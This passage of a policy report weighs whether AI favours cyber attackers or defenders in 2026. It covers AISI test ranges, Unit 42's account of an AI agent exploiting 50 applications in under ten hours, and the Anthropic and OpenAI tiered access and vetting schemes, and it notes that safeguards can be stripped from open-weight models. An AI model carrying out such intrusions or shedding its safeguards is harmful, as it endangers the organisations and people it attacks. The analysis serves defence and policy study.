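The second has come closest to happening. In 2026, models completed several of AISI's simulated intrusions from start to finish, although no security team was trying to stop them.

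The cost problem depends on what defenders have to search. Suppose a thorough test of one server costs $100. A company with 5,000 servers would pay $500,000 for each round of tests, while an attacker could test 20 of those servers for $2,000. But a software vendor can find and fix a flaw once for all its customers, so cost is a bigger problem for a company's own code and settings than for the software it buys. Costs are also falling. Solving AISI's hardest range cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra.

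Three experts writing for the National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term, in a report announced in June (Galvin, 2026, *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks*). In the longer term, they think AI could favour defenders by continuously finding and patching flaws and detecting and responding to attacks, all from one up-to-date picture of an organisation's systems. Attackers would find this hard to copy because they can't see those systems as well. The report is a rapid consultation without formal findings, and the experts note that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities. Their forecast rests on informed judgement, not on a new measurement of the balance between attackers and defenders.

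Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said at a press briefing in August 2026 that AI had already shifted the balance to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The team was investigating an attack on a customer in which an AI agent had exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than 10 hours. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, estimated that this would have taken at least 10 days without AI. That would make the attack at least 24 times faster, but the figure rests on one company's estimate for one case.

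Unit 42 also sells services to counter the threat it describes. Five days before the briefing, Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) announced that the team's AI defence service would use Claude Mythos 5. The company's *Get the Unit 42 Advantage* advertises another service as "shifting the advantage back to defenders". The warning may still be right, since Unit 42 sees many real intrusions, and the NCSC, which doesn't sell such services, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. But the claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders needs more support than a press briefing and one investigation.

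Much of the disagreement arises because the sources describe different periods. CNAS described the years up to 2025, including older and simpler kinds of AI, while Unit 42 described the summer of 2026. AI could have helped defenders more in the first period and attackers more in the second. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, thought in June 2025 that it was too early to tell who had the advantage, according to Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025). That was after the first capable agents were released but before the surge of 2026.

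Sources also disagree about some of the facts, especially who had the advantage before AI. CNAS and the National Academies say attackers had a structural advantage, while Rubin described the period as one of relative balance. If CNAS is right, a shift towards attackers widens an existing advantage.

The word "advantage" causes more trouble. CNAS emphasises how much defensive work AI can do, the National Academies how much it lowers the cost and skill an attack requires, and Unit 42 whether companies can respond in time. Lohn adds that people also use the offence-defence balance to mean the damage done, the money spent or the risk of conflict. These measures can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

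| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 4% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 200 |
| Average loss per success | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Total losses | $100 million | $80 million |

The police, who count victims, would say that attackers have gained, while an insurer that adds up losses would say that defenders have, and both would have the facts right.

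### Giving defenders a head start

Even if a powerful model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, its developer can favour defenders by giving vetted ones access earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. This is called differential access.

Project Glasswing is the best-known example. Its roughly 50 initial partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

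Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use was worth up to 25 times as much as the cash, although many maintainers lacked time. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund, again as usage credits, to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

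In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing. They came from over 15 countries, and many were in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations spreads the benefit, because one vendor's fix can protect all its customers. But the project had reached only about 200 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need access to the most advanced tools.

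Wider access requires a way to tell defenders from attackers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose a broader scheme than Anthropic in April, with more powerful tools for users who passed stricter checks. Both companies now have tiers:

| Tier | Main users | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws |
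| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | The highest-risk authorised testing |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | Finding flaws, incident response and checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved users who need specialised cyber models | Vulnerability research and exploit validation |

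Glasswing members are moving to Anthropic's top tier, where the US government helps review applications. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though heavy demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other uses in every tier.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the Red tier's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced cyber work such as developing exploit chains. The Blue tier's version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 per cent, barely more than the ordinary version's 1.5 per cent. The test covered the most attack-like work, so Blue may still be much more useful for everyday defence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense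 window narrows* recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. But a team that needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will probably have to qualify for Red.

Vetting can also exclude the people who need help most. Anthropic requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication, because an attacker who took over an approved account would also get the less restricted model. The company in the ransomware example didn't require multi-factor authentication for remote access, so it might not qualify. It could still benefit indirectly, because Anthropic can approve security firms to use its models on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their services.

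The head start lasts only until attackers get an equally good model. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Palo Alto Networks (2026) had forecast in April that advanced cyber capabilities would be commonplace within six months, including in open-source models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and whoever runs it can remove its safeguards. The National Academies therefore expect access controls to help only temporarily. But open-weight models also help defenders who failed the vetting or never applied.

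Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers get an equivalent one. A vendor takes one month to find a flaw and two more to release a patch. A customer who installs the patch within two months is safe at least a month before attackers get their model, but one who takes four months is exposed for a month. A hospital that takes the average of 471 days is exposed for about a year. The patch may also show attackers where the flaw is before their own models could have found it.

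Developers can renew the head start by giving defenders each new model first. Defenders would then stay a few months ahead in finding flaws that only the newest models can find. The head start would do little against attackers who use old flaws and default passwords, because cheap models are already good enough for that. It also wouldn't stop a state that has its own equally capable model.

A seven-month head start would be just long enough for the customer who takes four months to install a patch. The customer can get the same effect by installing the patch a month sooner, without waiting for AI companies or governments to slow the spread of powerful models.
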